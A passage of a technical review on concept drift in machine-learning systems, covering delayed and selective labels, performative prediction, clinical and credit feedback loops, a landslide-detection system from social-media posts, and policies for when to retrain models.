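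Late labels are a particular problem for oversampling, which creates new examples from the rare items it has already seen. If those items predate a drift, the synthetic examples reinforce the old pattern. Awad and Sengar tested whether nine oversampling methods gained more from re-evaluation than the plain models they build on. On the artificial streams, one method had a statistically significant extra gain at every delay, and three others had one only at the longest delay. On the real streams, only one method had a significant extra gain, and it used the simple naive Bayes model. The evidence for that gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0001 suggests, because the calculation treats 15 comparisons as independent when they come from five datasets at three delays each. With five independent datasets, the same test could not give a p-value below 0.06.

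Oversampling can still raise the final score. On the forest data, the best oversampling method scored 0.916, compared with 0.893 for the best plain model, but it replayed about ten times as many items as the stream contained. Methods that did best on the artificial streams mostly lost their lead on the real ones.

### Choosing what to label when answers are slow

In active learning, the system chooses which items people should label, usually those it is least certain about. This works less well when labels arrive late. Suppose a new meme makes up 5% of posts and the filter is uncertain about every copy. People can label ten of every 1,000 posts, and each label arrives 1,000 posts after the request. The filter stays just as uncertain about the meme until the first label arrives, so it may use all ten requests on copies of the meme when two or three would have been enough. A better system keeps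 track of pending requests and gives low priority to posts that resemble them.

A system that requests labels should also account for how useful each label will be when it arrives. With fading weights of exp(−0.01j), an example that is 1,000 posts old has a weight of 0.00005, so a label that arrives that late would have almost no effect. The system must give weight to old examples for longer than their labels take to arrive. A quick label from a volunteer can be more useful than a perfect one from an expert who answers after the drift is over.

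The system should request labels for some posts chosen at random. The filter is confident in its wrong classification of "Huge landslide in Ohio" in November, so requesting labels only for uncertain posts would never reveal the mistake. Labels for randomly chosen posts also give a fair measure of accuracy, as Prati and de Faria note. If a filter is wrong on 40% of the tenth of posts where its confidence is low and on 1% of the rest, its true error rate is about 5%, but an estimate from the low-confidence posts alone would be 40%.

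### Streams whose labels never come

Alencar and colleagues treat a missing label as one with an infinite delay. If that applies to everything after the first batch, a system can try to follow each class as it moves. A typical clustering method works like this:

1. It divides the labelled batch into clusters of similar items and gives each cluster the label of its members.
2. When an unlabelled batch arrives, it finds the clusters in that batch.
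3. It matches each new cluster to the nearest old one and copies the label.
4. It labels each item according to its cluster, discards the old clusters and waits for the next batch.

Like gradual self-training, this method requires incremental drift in small steps. In the earlier example, where the negatives start at −1 and the positives at +1, the method still labels both groups correctly if they move in steps of 0.5. If both groups move 1.2 to the right in one step, the negatives are at 0.2, which is closer to where the positives were, so the method labels both groups positive. In this example, each group has to move less than half the distance between the two groups in each batch.

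Even when data drifts in small steps, a method without labels can lose track of which class is which if the classes meet. Suppose two classes move towards each other, merge at 0 and then separate until one is at −1 and the other at +1. The unlabelled data is identical whether they passed through each other or turned back. If the method matches the classes to the wrong clusters after they separate, it will label every item incorrectly from then on, even though the clusters look as clear as they did at the start. Clustering also can't detect a change of meaning within a cluster that stays still, such as when posts containing the word "landslide" start to refer to an election.

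A few labels can settle such cases. With two well-separated clusters, one correct label from each shows whether they have swapped. For a system with 20 clusters, checking five posts in each would take 100 labels. A team that can't label that many posts can't measure the system's accuracy either.

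## What if the model changes the data it later learns from?

A model's decisions can leave some labels missing, as when a bank rejects loan applicants and never finds out whether they would have repaid. Predictions can also change the outcome, as when a doctor acts on a warning and the patient recovers. In both cases, the next model learns from data that the current model helped to produce.

### Selective labels

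Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that a decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. In Prati and de Faria's notation for missing labels, A_k is 0 for everyone the judge keeps in jail.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender each month, and its model approves 600. Then the job market improves for the kind of people the model rejects, and their risk of default falls from 20% to 5%.

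| Per 1,000 applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 576 | 576 |
| Approved, and default | 24 | 24 |
| Rejected, but would repay | 320 | 380 |
| Rejected, and would default | 80 | 20 |

The lender sees only the first two rows, which haven't changed. The default rate on its loans is still 4%, so a drift detector that monitors this rate won't detect anything, and retraining on the latest loans produces the same model. Waiting doesn't help. Hiring more labellers doesn't help either, because nobody can tell from an application whether that person would have repaid. If the applications look the same as before, a detector that uses only inputs will also miss the change.

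A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves. If those applicants became riskier, defaults would rise and the lender would eventually notice. Retraining therefore tends to correct wrong approvals, but wrong rejections can last indefinitely because they produce no repayment data.

Selective labels also distort tests of a new model. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for such a test comes from the decision system that the new model is supposed to improve. In a simulation by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, the applicants a credit model would approve had a default rate of about 1.4% when the model was tested on people whom earlier models had already accepted, but about 21% when it was tested on a representative sample of applicants.

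### Random audits

In a random audit, the lender uses a lottery to approve a few applicants whom the model would reject, then sees whether they repay. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $50 and a default costs it $500, so lending is profitable when the risk of default is below about 9%. If the lender audits 100 rejected applicants, it should see about 20 defaults at the old risk and about five at the new risk, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

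If nothing has changed, those 100 loans together lose $6,000 on average. If the risk has fallen to 5%, they earn about $2,250, and the lender learns it has been giving up $9,000 in profit for every 1,000 applicants. An audit doesn't remove the label delay, because the lender still has to wait for the loans to run their course. The audited loans also need extra weight in the training data. If the lender audits one rejected applicant in 20, each audited loan needs a weight of 20 because it represents 20 people.

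Audits cost more when most rejections are correct. Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it accepted in the normal way. Kozodoi and colleagues don't report what this cost, but elsewhere they assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with the lender recovering half of what a defaulter owes. Under those assumptions, the random loans would have lost about $80 each, or $158,000 in total. The assumptions come partly from US data, so this is only a rough estimate of Monedo's loss.

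A court can't release defendants by lottery. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* instead uses the nearly random way that New York City assigns judges to bail cases. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed. Those defendants' outcomes supply some of the missing labels, and the resulting algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately than conventional ones. The method can't supply labels for defendants whom every judge would jail.

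### Guessing the missing labels

It's cheaper to infer what rejected applicants would have done. Let a = 1 if the lender approves someone and a = 0 if it doesn't. The simplest methods assume that

P(y|x, a = 1) = P(y|x, a = 0)

so approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details carry the same risk. This holds if the decision depends only on those details. It can fail if a loan officer also reacts to something that the application leaves out, just as a judge sees how a defendant behaves in court.

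Even when the assumption holds, a strict cut-off may leave no approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and reweighting the approved loans can't make up for their absence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* similarly argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even without hidden information. It proposes filling in some of the missing labels by using cases on which experts consistently agree.

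Kozodoi and colleagues tested several kinds of guess against Monedo's random loans. The score, as in the sepsis study, measures how well a model ranks people by risk, and a random ranking scores 0.5. Training on accepted loans alone scored 0.798. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered this to 0.668. Their method, which adds pseudo-labels for a selected group of rejected applicants, raised it to 0.817.

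In this study, correcting the test helped more than correcting the training data. When a model was tested only on accepted loans, its measured score was off by about 0.12. The study's alternative repeatedly draws plausible labels for the rejected applicants, based on each person's estimated risk, and averages the results. This reduced the error to about 0.01.

However, these methods would not have caught the fall from 20% to 5% in the earlier example, because they infer labels from existing risk scores, and the lender's existing model would still score the rejected applicants at 20%. Kozodoi and colleagues also drew every batch of simulated applicants from the same distribution, so their simulation didn't test the methods under drift. The lender needs some new outcomes from people like those it rejects, which the audit provides.

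### Predictions that change the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route and so fills that route with traffic. A spammer who rewords messages to get past a filter is also responding to a model, though with hostile intent.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that a model changes the data it later learns from whenever its predictions concern people. That seems too broad, since a prediction that nobody sees or acts on doesn't change the data.

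Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the standard theory in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution that the data follows once that model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one item with its label. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible PR(θ). It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data gives the same model again:

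θ_S = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

In the second formula, the distribution stays fixed while θ varies. A team that retrains on last month's data makes the same simplification, because it looks for the best model for D(θ_old), but deploying the new model changes the distribution to D(θ_new).

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a website predicts the price of a trading card, and buyers use the prediction as a guide. If the site predicts θ dollars, the card sells for 10 + εθ dollars on average. The site retrains by setting θ to the average price of the latest sales, which minimises the squared error on those sales.

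| Prediction | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 retraining | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 | 15 | 22 |
| After 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| After 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| After 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit |

The stable prediction solves θ = 10 + εθ, so θ = 10/(1 − ε). In the first case, ε = 0.5 and the stable prediction is 20. In the second, ε = 1.2 and the formula gives −50, an impossible price, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it.

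*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, gives the general theorem. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least it curves upwards as the parameters change. When γ is large, one model is clearly the best, and a small change in the data doesn't move that optimum far.
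- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. When β is large, a small change in the data can have a strong effect on training.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the website's squared error, (z − θ)², both γ and β are 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

The review adds that convexity without the minimum curvature γ is not enough. The loss of a neural network usually isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle down for the models that many companies use, though it still may.

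Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Starting from zero, the website gets within 10 cents of the stable price after eight retrainings if ε = 0.5, but only after 66 if ε = 0.9. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a large social-media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, 66 deployments could take about two years, and D(θ) may well change for unrelated reasons by then.

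Including old data can make retraining converge faster, or converge where it otherwise wouldn't. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that training on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point on a broader class of problems. For example, suppose an app predicts how many hundred cars will use a road, and a high prediction keeps drivers away, so the true figure is 10 − 1.2θ. Starting from 4, ordinary retraining gives 5.2, 3.8, 5.5, 3.4 and 5.9, with wider and wider swings. Training on the latest two rounds gives 5.2, 4.5, 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6, and settles at about 4.5. A short window, the usual response to fast drift, would be a mistake here. The same averaging doesn't help the website with ε = 1.2, whose predictions keep rising.

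### Stable but not optimal

With ε = 0.5, a prediction of $20 is both stable and optimal as long as the spread of prices stays the same. Now suppose high predictions also attract speculators, so that the variance of the price is 2θ. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = (10 − 0.5θ)² + 2θ

The stable prediction is still $20, with a risk of 40. The optimal prediction is $16, which lowers the risk to 36 by keeping some speculators away. But if the site predicts $16, the average price is $18. Its engineers would conclude that the prediction is $2 too low, and retraining would move it back towards $20.

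Neither definition depends on whether the outcome is good for anyone. At the stable point, the website's prediction is right on average, so checking only its accuracy would not reveal that the card sells for twice what it would have if the website had predicted zero.

### Clinical models that prevent what they predict

A hospital wants its risk model's warnings to change patients' outcomes. Suppose 100 patients with a certain set of test results arrive each month, and 40 would die without extra treatment. The model estimates each patient's risk of death at 40%, above its alert threshold of 30%. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents half of the deaths.

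The records now show 20 deaths. If the treatment isn't among the model's inputs, a retrained model learns that such patients have a 20% risk and stops raising alerts for them. Doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 patients die the next month. Another retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle continues.

No single prediction is stable here, because the death rate jumps when the prediction crosses 30%. A system that switched at random between predictions of 29% and 31% would be nearly stable. It would raise alerts for half of the patients, about 30 would die, and both predictions would be nearly right. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* studies such mixtures of models and how many deployments it takes to find them. But in this example, ten more patients die each month under the mixture than when everyone is treated, so a hospital should prefer the model that leads to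 treating everyone, even though its predictions look wrong.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of such effects by Vaid and colleagues, who used data from 130,000 admissions to critical care. They examined three situations:

- A hospital uses a model that predicts deaths, then retrains it. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
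- A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new model to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second and third results mean that a team can worsen a model's performance by introducing another model, even if it leaves the first unchanged. But these losses were simulated, and their size depends on how often doctors act on an alert and how well the treatment works.

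A useful model can also look broken before anyone retrains it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors who treat some of the patients a model flags, and found that its measured accuracy dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat 90% of them and the treatment works 80% of the time, the number who deteriorate is

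60 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 17

The model's precision seems to have fallen from 60% to 17%, although it identifies at-risk patients as well as before. A drift detector that monitors the model's errors would probably raise an alarm, and the team might replace the model because of an apparent drop that its own help caused.

A random audit here would mean hiding some alerts from doctors, which is hard to justify if the treatment is known to work. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes. A less drastic measure is to record who saw each alert and what they did. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends tracking the affected patients, and most of the proposed remedies need this information. With this record, a team can include treatment as an input to the next model. But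 if doctors treat every flagged patient, the data still won't show what happens to those patients without treatment.

### Google Flu Trends

A company can also change a model's data by changing a different product. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the official figures.

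Changes to the search engine are one proposed cause of the errors. In June 2011, Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms. In February 2012, it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both features could lead someone with a cold to search for flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors.

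The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. Alarming news coverage may have contributed, but it can't easily explain two years of overestimates. The original model was also prone to chance matches, since its developers searched 50 million terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season.

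The flu estimates didn't cause the change, so this isn't performative prediction in the strict sense. The problem was easier to correct than the clinical feedback because reliable labels arrived within weeks. Combining Flu Trends with delayed official figures would have cut its average error by about half, and using the delayed figures alone would have cut the error by about a third.

### How large are the effects in live systems?

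Measurements from live systems are much rarer than simulations. The measured effects range from one too small to distinguish from zero to a change of about a fifth in what people click on.

One of the longest-running systems predicted which Wisconsin schoolchildren were at risk of not finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. It compared otherwise very similar students just on either side of the cut-off for a higher risk category. Being in the higher category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the true effect may be zero. Restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system didn't make the result clearer.

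The predictions sorted students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, versus 70% of the high-risk group. If the 5% estimate is right, feedback would make a retrained model too optimistic about flagged students, but the error would be small compared with the gap between the groups. But the estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and schools may have done more for those at the highest risk.

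Feedback is stronger where a model decides what people see. *Performative Power* (2022) uses earlier measurements of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.48 clicks per 100 views to a base of 2.33, an increase of 21%. If two advertisements are equally good, the one that happens to start on top will collect more clicks, and a system that ranks by clicks alone will keep it there. Occasionally swapping them at random would reveal that they are equally good. Outsiders can run such tests too. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results to measure how the order affects clicks.

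In other live systems, the effect is plausible but hard to isolate. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the third version's scores when researchers were developing the fourth. If a high score led a doctor to prevent an admission, the fourth version would learn from a patient who seemed to be at low risk.

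Wisconsin has the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never told schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help each student received. An average effect of five percentage points could mean that every flagged student benefited a little, or that one in ten got help that raised their chance of graduating by 50 points. In the second case, a retrained model would be badly wrong about the students who most needed the same help again.

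## Can a system adapt for years without these assumptions?

A system can adapt for years without most of the closed-world assumptions if it has a steady supply of correct labels from outside. The landslide filter gets its labels from news reports and physical sensors. About 94% of the posts it receives are irrelevant, there are too many to label by hand, and nobody knew in advance how the language in them would change. Suprem and colleagues trained the original classifiers on posts from 2014 and tested the updated system on posts from 2018.

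### Labels from news and sensors

News about landslides is reliable but usually appears two or three days late. Posts appear sooner but are often about something else. The system therefore uses posts to detect landslides, and later uses news and sensor readings to work out which posts were relevant. Suprem and Pu (2019), in *ASSED*, describe the procedure:

1. The system builds a list of confirmed landslides. A news article tagged "landslide" or "mudslide" is enough to add one. So is an earthquake above magnitude 7 if it rained within three days. An earthquake above magnitude 6 also needs an official forecast that put the chance of a landslide above 30%.
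2. It works out which place each post is about. Fewer than 0.5% of posts carry coordinates, so it searches the text for place names, including the locations of recently confirmed landslides.
3. It divides the globe into cells about 4.6 km wide at the equator and looks for posts in the same cell as a confirmed landslide, up to three days before or after it.
4. It labels those posts "relevant".
5. At the end of each month, it trains new classifiers on the labelled posts and updates copies of the old ones.

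On average, this method labels less than 5% of posts. The labels are usually right, because someone who writes "landslide" about a town that has just had one is probably not writing about an election. But if the town's mayor wins by a landslide that week, posts about the victory are also labeled "relevant".

A post that matches no news report may still be relevant, because the news often misses small landslides in rural areas. The system therefore takes its negative examples from posts that a keyword filter has rejected, such as those containing "election". In EventMapper, the successor system, Suprem and Pu delete the keyword from these posts before training so that a classifier can't learn to look for it.

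EventMapper also updates the filter's keywords, using the five most common terms in posts that the classifiers rejected. This removes 10% to 20% of irrelevant posts with little computation, but it could reinforce a mistake. If the classifiers reject many posts about an election in Ohio, "Ohio" might become a rejected keyword, and posts about a real landslide there would then become negative examples.

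### Detecting drift by distance

Suprem added a way to detect drift without labels. A program turns each post into a list of 300 numbers, so that posts with similar wording are close together. It then finds the centre of the posts used to train a classifier and measures how far each post is from that centre.

Few posts are near the centre, and most lie in a band around it. This is normal when data has many dimensions. If 300 independent features each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, almost every item is between 15 and 20 units from the centre. The method picks a band that holds a chosen share of the posts, such as half, and compares the distances in the old and new windows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

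D = Σ P_old(d) ln(P_old(d)/P_new(d))

Suppose the band has a near, a middle and a far part. The old posts are split 20%, 60% and 20% between them, and the new posts 10%, 50% and 40%. Then D ≈ 0.11, while identical splits would give 0. If D exceeds a threshold, the system reports drift.

The bands also determine which posts each classifier learns from. The system stores posts inside a classifier's band in that classifier's memory and uses them to update the classifier. It stores posts outside every band in a general memory and uses them to train new classifiers. For each new post, the system can choose the nearest stored classifiers and combine their votes, so a classifier trained on last November's election posts can be useful again this November.

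The method measures how far posts are from the centre, but not in which direction. Suppose half of the old posts are at −1 on a line and half are at +1, so the centre is 0 and every post is 1 away from it. If all the new posts are at +1, they are also 1 away, so the method detects nothing even though half of the old distribution is gone. Like all input-only detectors, it also misses any change in what a text means when the text itself stays the same.

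The results depended heavily on the distance measure. With cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers) or Manhattan distance (which adds up the absolute differences), alarms became rarer as the system learned more of the stream. With ordinary Euclidean distance, alarms continued late into the stream and triggered unnecessary updates, and the classifiers performed poorly.

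Suprem blames the number of dimensions, which makes Euclidean distances too similar to be informative. This explanation seems incomplete, because in the example with 300 normal features, the standard deviation of the distances is about 4% of their average under both Euclidean and Manhattan distance. Euclidean distance also squares each difference, which gives a few extreme features more influence, and that may matter more in noisy text. Nobody has labelled the true drifts in this stream, so it is hard to check which alarms were false.

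### Spreading the trusted labels

The 5% of posts with trusted labels are too few to retrain all the classifiers, so Suprem also uses posts with predicted labels. Each trusted post has a weight of 1 in training. Any other post counts only if its predicted label agrees with that of the nearest trusted post, and its weight is meant to fall with the distance d between them:

w = exp(αd)

The designer chooses a small weight θ_w that a post should have at distance λ. The paper then sets α = −ln(θ_w/λ), which is a mistake, because it makes the weight grow with distance. With θ_w = 0.01 and λ = 0.3, a post at distance 0.3 gets a weight of 2.8 instead of 0.01, and so counts for nearly three times as much as a trusted post. The formula that does what Suprem describes is

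α = ln(θ_w)/λ

With the same settings, this gives a weight of 1 at distance 0, 0.22 at distance 0.1 and 0.01 at distance 0.3. The paper's pseudocode repeats the mistake, so the program may have contained it too.

Even the corrected formula relies on similar posts having the same label. A post about a landslide victory in Ohio can be almost identical to a trusted post about a mudslide there, and if the classifier mislabels it, the post enters the training data with the wrong label and nearly full weight. The sampling method that Botos and colleagues proposed for late labels avoids this risk because it trains only on past items whose correct labels have arrived.

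### Results from 2018

*Event Detection in Noisy Streaming Data* (Suprem and Pu, 2019) gives F1 scores for six months. Its counts of matched posts are the same as those Suprem and colleagues report for July to December 2018, so the scores cover those months.

| Month | Matched posts | Static classifiers | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 189 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| August | 106 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
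| September | 193 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| October | 249 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| November | 885 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| December | 223 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

In the best-known result, from December, the adaptive system scored 0.988 and the static classifiers scored 0.762. Their averages over all six months were 0.90 and 0.61, so the adaptive system's December score was higher than usual, but its lead was smaller. The static classifiers did worst in November, when the United States held midterm elections.

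Suprem also scored static classifiers on successive groups of 100 posts and found "accuracy" as low as 4%, but this is an F1 score, not the share of posts labelled correctly. A filter that finds one relevant post and makes 48 mistakes has an F1 score of 2/(2 + 48) = 4%, although it labels 52 of the 100 posts correctly.

With spread labels and Manhattan distance, precision stayed above 90% in 2018. Suprem also tried detectors that monitor errors, such as the Drift Detection Method, without spreading the labels. Performance fell so quickly that Suprem stopped those tests halfway through the stream.

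The monthly test sets contain only 212 to 1,770 posts, but chance can't explain a gap as large as December's 0.23 on 446 posts. A bigger problem is that Suprem and colleagues seem to have balanced the classes, since exactly half of the posts in each month are matched posts. Balancing would inflate the F1 score, as with the malware classifiers in *TESSERACT*. A filter that catches 90% of relevant posts and wrongly accepts 10% of irrelevant ones has an F1 score of 0.90 on a balanced test, but only 0.52 if 6% of posts are relevant.

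The test labels also come from the same matching process as the training labels. If matching wrongly marks posts about the mayor's victory as relevant, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. The test can't measure how well the system recognises landslides that the news missed, which is where it would be most useful. If the negative examples in the test came from the keyword filter, as they do in training, they are probably easier to recognise than irrelevant posts that get past it.

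### How many landslides did it find?

In December 2018, the adaptive system reported 519 landslides, and the older static system reported 149 of them. The adaptive system's count was 3.5 times as high, an increase of 248%, not the 348% that Suprem and Pu give. Over the six months, the totals were 6,027 and 2,647, a ratio of about 2.3.

Nobody has an independent count of the landslides that happened, so some of the extra events may be false. In EventMapper, more than half of the detected events depend on a single post, and a reliable source confirms only about 5%. The adaptive system also has changes unrelated to drift. It represents text differently from the old system and finds locations for more posts, and a post without a location can't count towards any event.

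The system also depends on sources that can change or disappear. It got landslide reports from the US Geological Survey until the agency stopped providing up-to-date ones, so the developers had to find replacements. For floods, EventMapper uses a network of 9,298 river gauges in the United States, of which 37% were broken or out of date. If a news site closed its local offices, the system would gradually get fewer labels from those areas.

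Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that the meanings of words can shift within hours, which is too fast for monthly updates. Updating monthly also makes it hard to tell what the drift detector contributes. Suprem and colleagues compared the adaptive system with classifiers that were never updated, so retraining every month on the matched posts, without a detector, might have worked just as well.

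### Two years of smart devices

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what a drift detector adds. The classifier identifies smart devices, such as speakers and cameras, from the sizes and timing of the data they send. An internet provider could use it to warn customers about insecure devices. The data is 3.8 million traffic records, collected from 21 types of device in a laboratory between October 2021 and December 2023.

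A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on the first three months had an F1 score of 0.974, averaged over the device types. Without retraining, its score began to decline in mid-2022, then partly recovered in late 2023 as some devices became easier to recognise again. Retraining every week on all the new records almost eliminated the decline, but required about 33,000 labels a week.

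To reduce that number, Azizi and colleagues built a detector that learns the usual values of 22 features for each type of device. It flags a record if any feature is unusual for the type that the classifier predicted. When they left the classifier and detector unchanged for two years, the detector flagged 77% of misclassified records, but also 51% of correctly classified ones. Some false alarms would occur even without drift, because each feature would still have up to a 1% chance of looking unusual. With 22 independent features, the detector would flag up to 20% of normal records.

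They then retrained the classifier every week on different selections of labelled records:

| Records to label | Share labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Those the detector flags | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| A random sample, as many as the detector flags | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| A random sample of fixed size | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those with the least confident predictions | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| A random sample, larger when the detector flags more | 0.083% | 0.893 |
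| A random sample, with a random rate each week | 0.050% | 0.880 |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that a detector is more useful for choosing how many records to label than for choosing which ones. The first two rows don't prove this, because the random sample contained almost four times as many labels. The detector also learned from the new labels, and it flagged more records when those labels came from a random sample. In the fairer comparison, at 0.1%, the random sample beat the least confident predictions by only about one point.

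The Google Nest Mini shows the problem with the detector's choices more clearly. In the week of July 30, 2022, the classifier's F1 score for this device fell from 0.938 to 0.446. The next week, after retraining on the flagged records, it fell further to 0.389. Those records covered only part of the device's new behaviour, so the classifier never learned the rest.

The evidence that a detector should decide how many records to label is also weak. Labelling more records when the detector flagged more scored 0.893, compared with 0.880 for a random rate, but it used about 65% more labels, or 0.083% of records. Linear interpolation between the scores for labelling 0.05% and 0.1% of records gives 0.891 at that rate. That leaves a difference of about 0.002, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

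The most useful result may be how few labels were needed. Labelling a random 0.1% of records, about 33 a week, scored only two points lower than labelling the detector's choices, which took about 27 times as many labels. This depends on a strong signal, since every record came from one of the 21 devices, whereas only about two of 33 random posts from the landslide stream would be relevant. The laboratory also provided correct labels within a week and introduced no new types of device.

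### Scheduled or triggered retraining

A team can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain a limited number of times, and the old model stayed in use until its replacement was ready.

Whether the model also learned from each item as it arrived mattered most. When it did, no retraining policy improved accuracy meaningfully over never retraining. Otherwise, the choice of policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. The fixed schedule was best for abrupt and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 points on the synthetic data. Waiting for an alarm was better only for recurring drift.

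The triggered policies failed in different ways. A simple threshold on the error rate used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. ADWIN often missed gradual drift and left many of its retrainings unused. Retraining right after an alarm can also produce a poor model, because most of the recent data still comes from the old distribution. A scheduled policy retrains again on the next scheduled date, but a detector may not raise another alarm.

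Schedules can also fail if training is slow. Suppose a team plans to retrain every 500 items, but 520 items arrive in the time it takes to train and deploy a new model. Each retraining is still running when the next is due, so the system skips every other one and produces half as many new models as the team planned.

Dasari's results apply only to streams where drift does real harm, because Dasari screened out real-world datasets where it didn't. In a set of 590,000 card transactions, for example, 190 of the 428 features shifted significantly, but the model's performance didn't consistently get worse. ADWIN still used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 tests. In every run, the correct label was also available immediately after the prediction.

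*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a preregistered test, with criteria fixed in advance, in which a system that retrains only when triggered did not beat one that retrains every 3,000 items. On stable streams, the triggered system never retrained, while the scheduled one retrained three times unnecessarily. Once the researchers included a realistic cost for each retraining, the scheduled system no longer had a detectable advantage on any type of stream, and the triggered system cost less on the stable ones.

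A retraining trigger that needs no labels can work if the drift shows up in the inputs. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), such a trigger performed nearly as well as daily retraining on synthetic, financial and web-traffic data. On the synthetic data, it retrained 15% as often, and the average loss differed by less than 0.5%. It did much worse than daily retraining on heart recordings, where the relation between the recordings and their labels had drifted.

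### When retraining pays

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off between two costs. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error, and N the number of predictions per period. The relative cost of retraining is

α = c/(eN)

If the team retrains r times, the total cost is

eN(αr + the sum of the error rates in all periods)

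Suppose each retraining costs $5,000, each error costs $10, and the model makes 10,000 predictions a week. Then α = 0.05. A retraining that lowers the error rate by one percentage point pays for itself after five weeks, if the improvement lasts that long.

In a simple case, this also gives the best schedule. If the error rate rises by g each week after a retraining, and the team retrains every k weeks, the average weekly cost, divided by eN, is

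α/k + g(k − 1)/2

plus the error rate of a fresh model. The cost is lowest at k = √(2α/g). With α = 0.05 and an error rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, the team should retrain every ten weeks. If retraining became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double.

Without assuming steady drift, Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on the best number of retrainings. Over T periods, the limit is T − √(α/L), where L is the largest difference in error rate between the models for two consecutive periods when both are tested on the same data. In this example, L = 0.001, so the limit for a year is 44 retrainings, while the best number is four or five. The limit is therefore useful mainly for showing that a short project shouldn't retrain at all.

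They also propose a method that forecasts the performance of present and future models from a small number of past ones, and retrains when the expected saving is large enough given the uncertainty. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets. Drift detectors worked well when retraining was cheap, but retrained far too often when it was expensive, because their alarms don't depend on the cost of retraining. The new method does assume that past changes in performance help to predict future ones.

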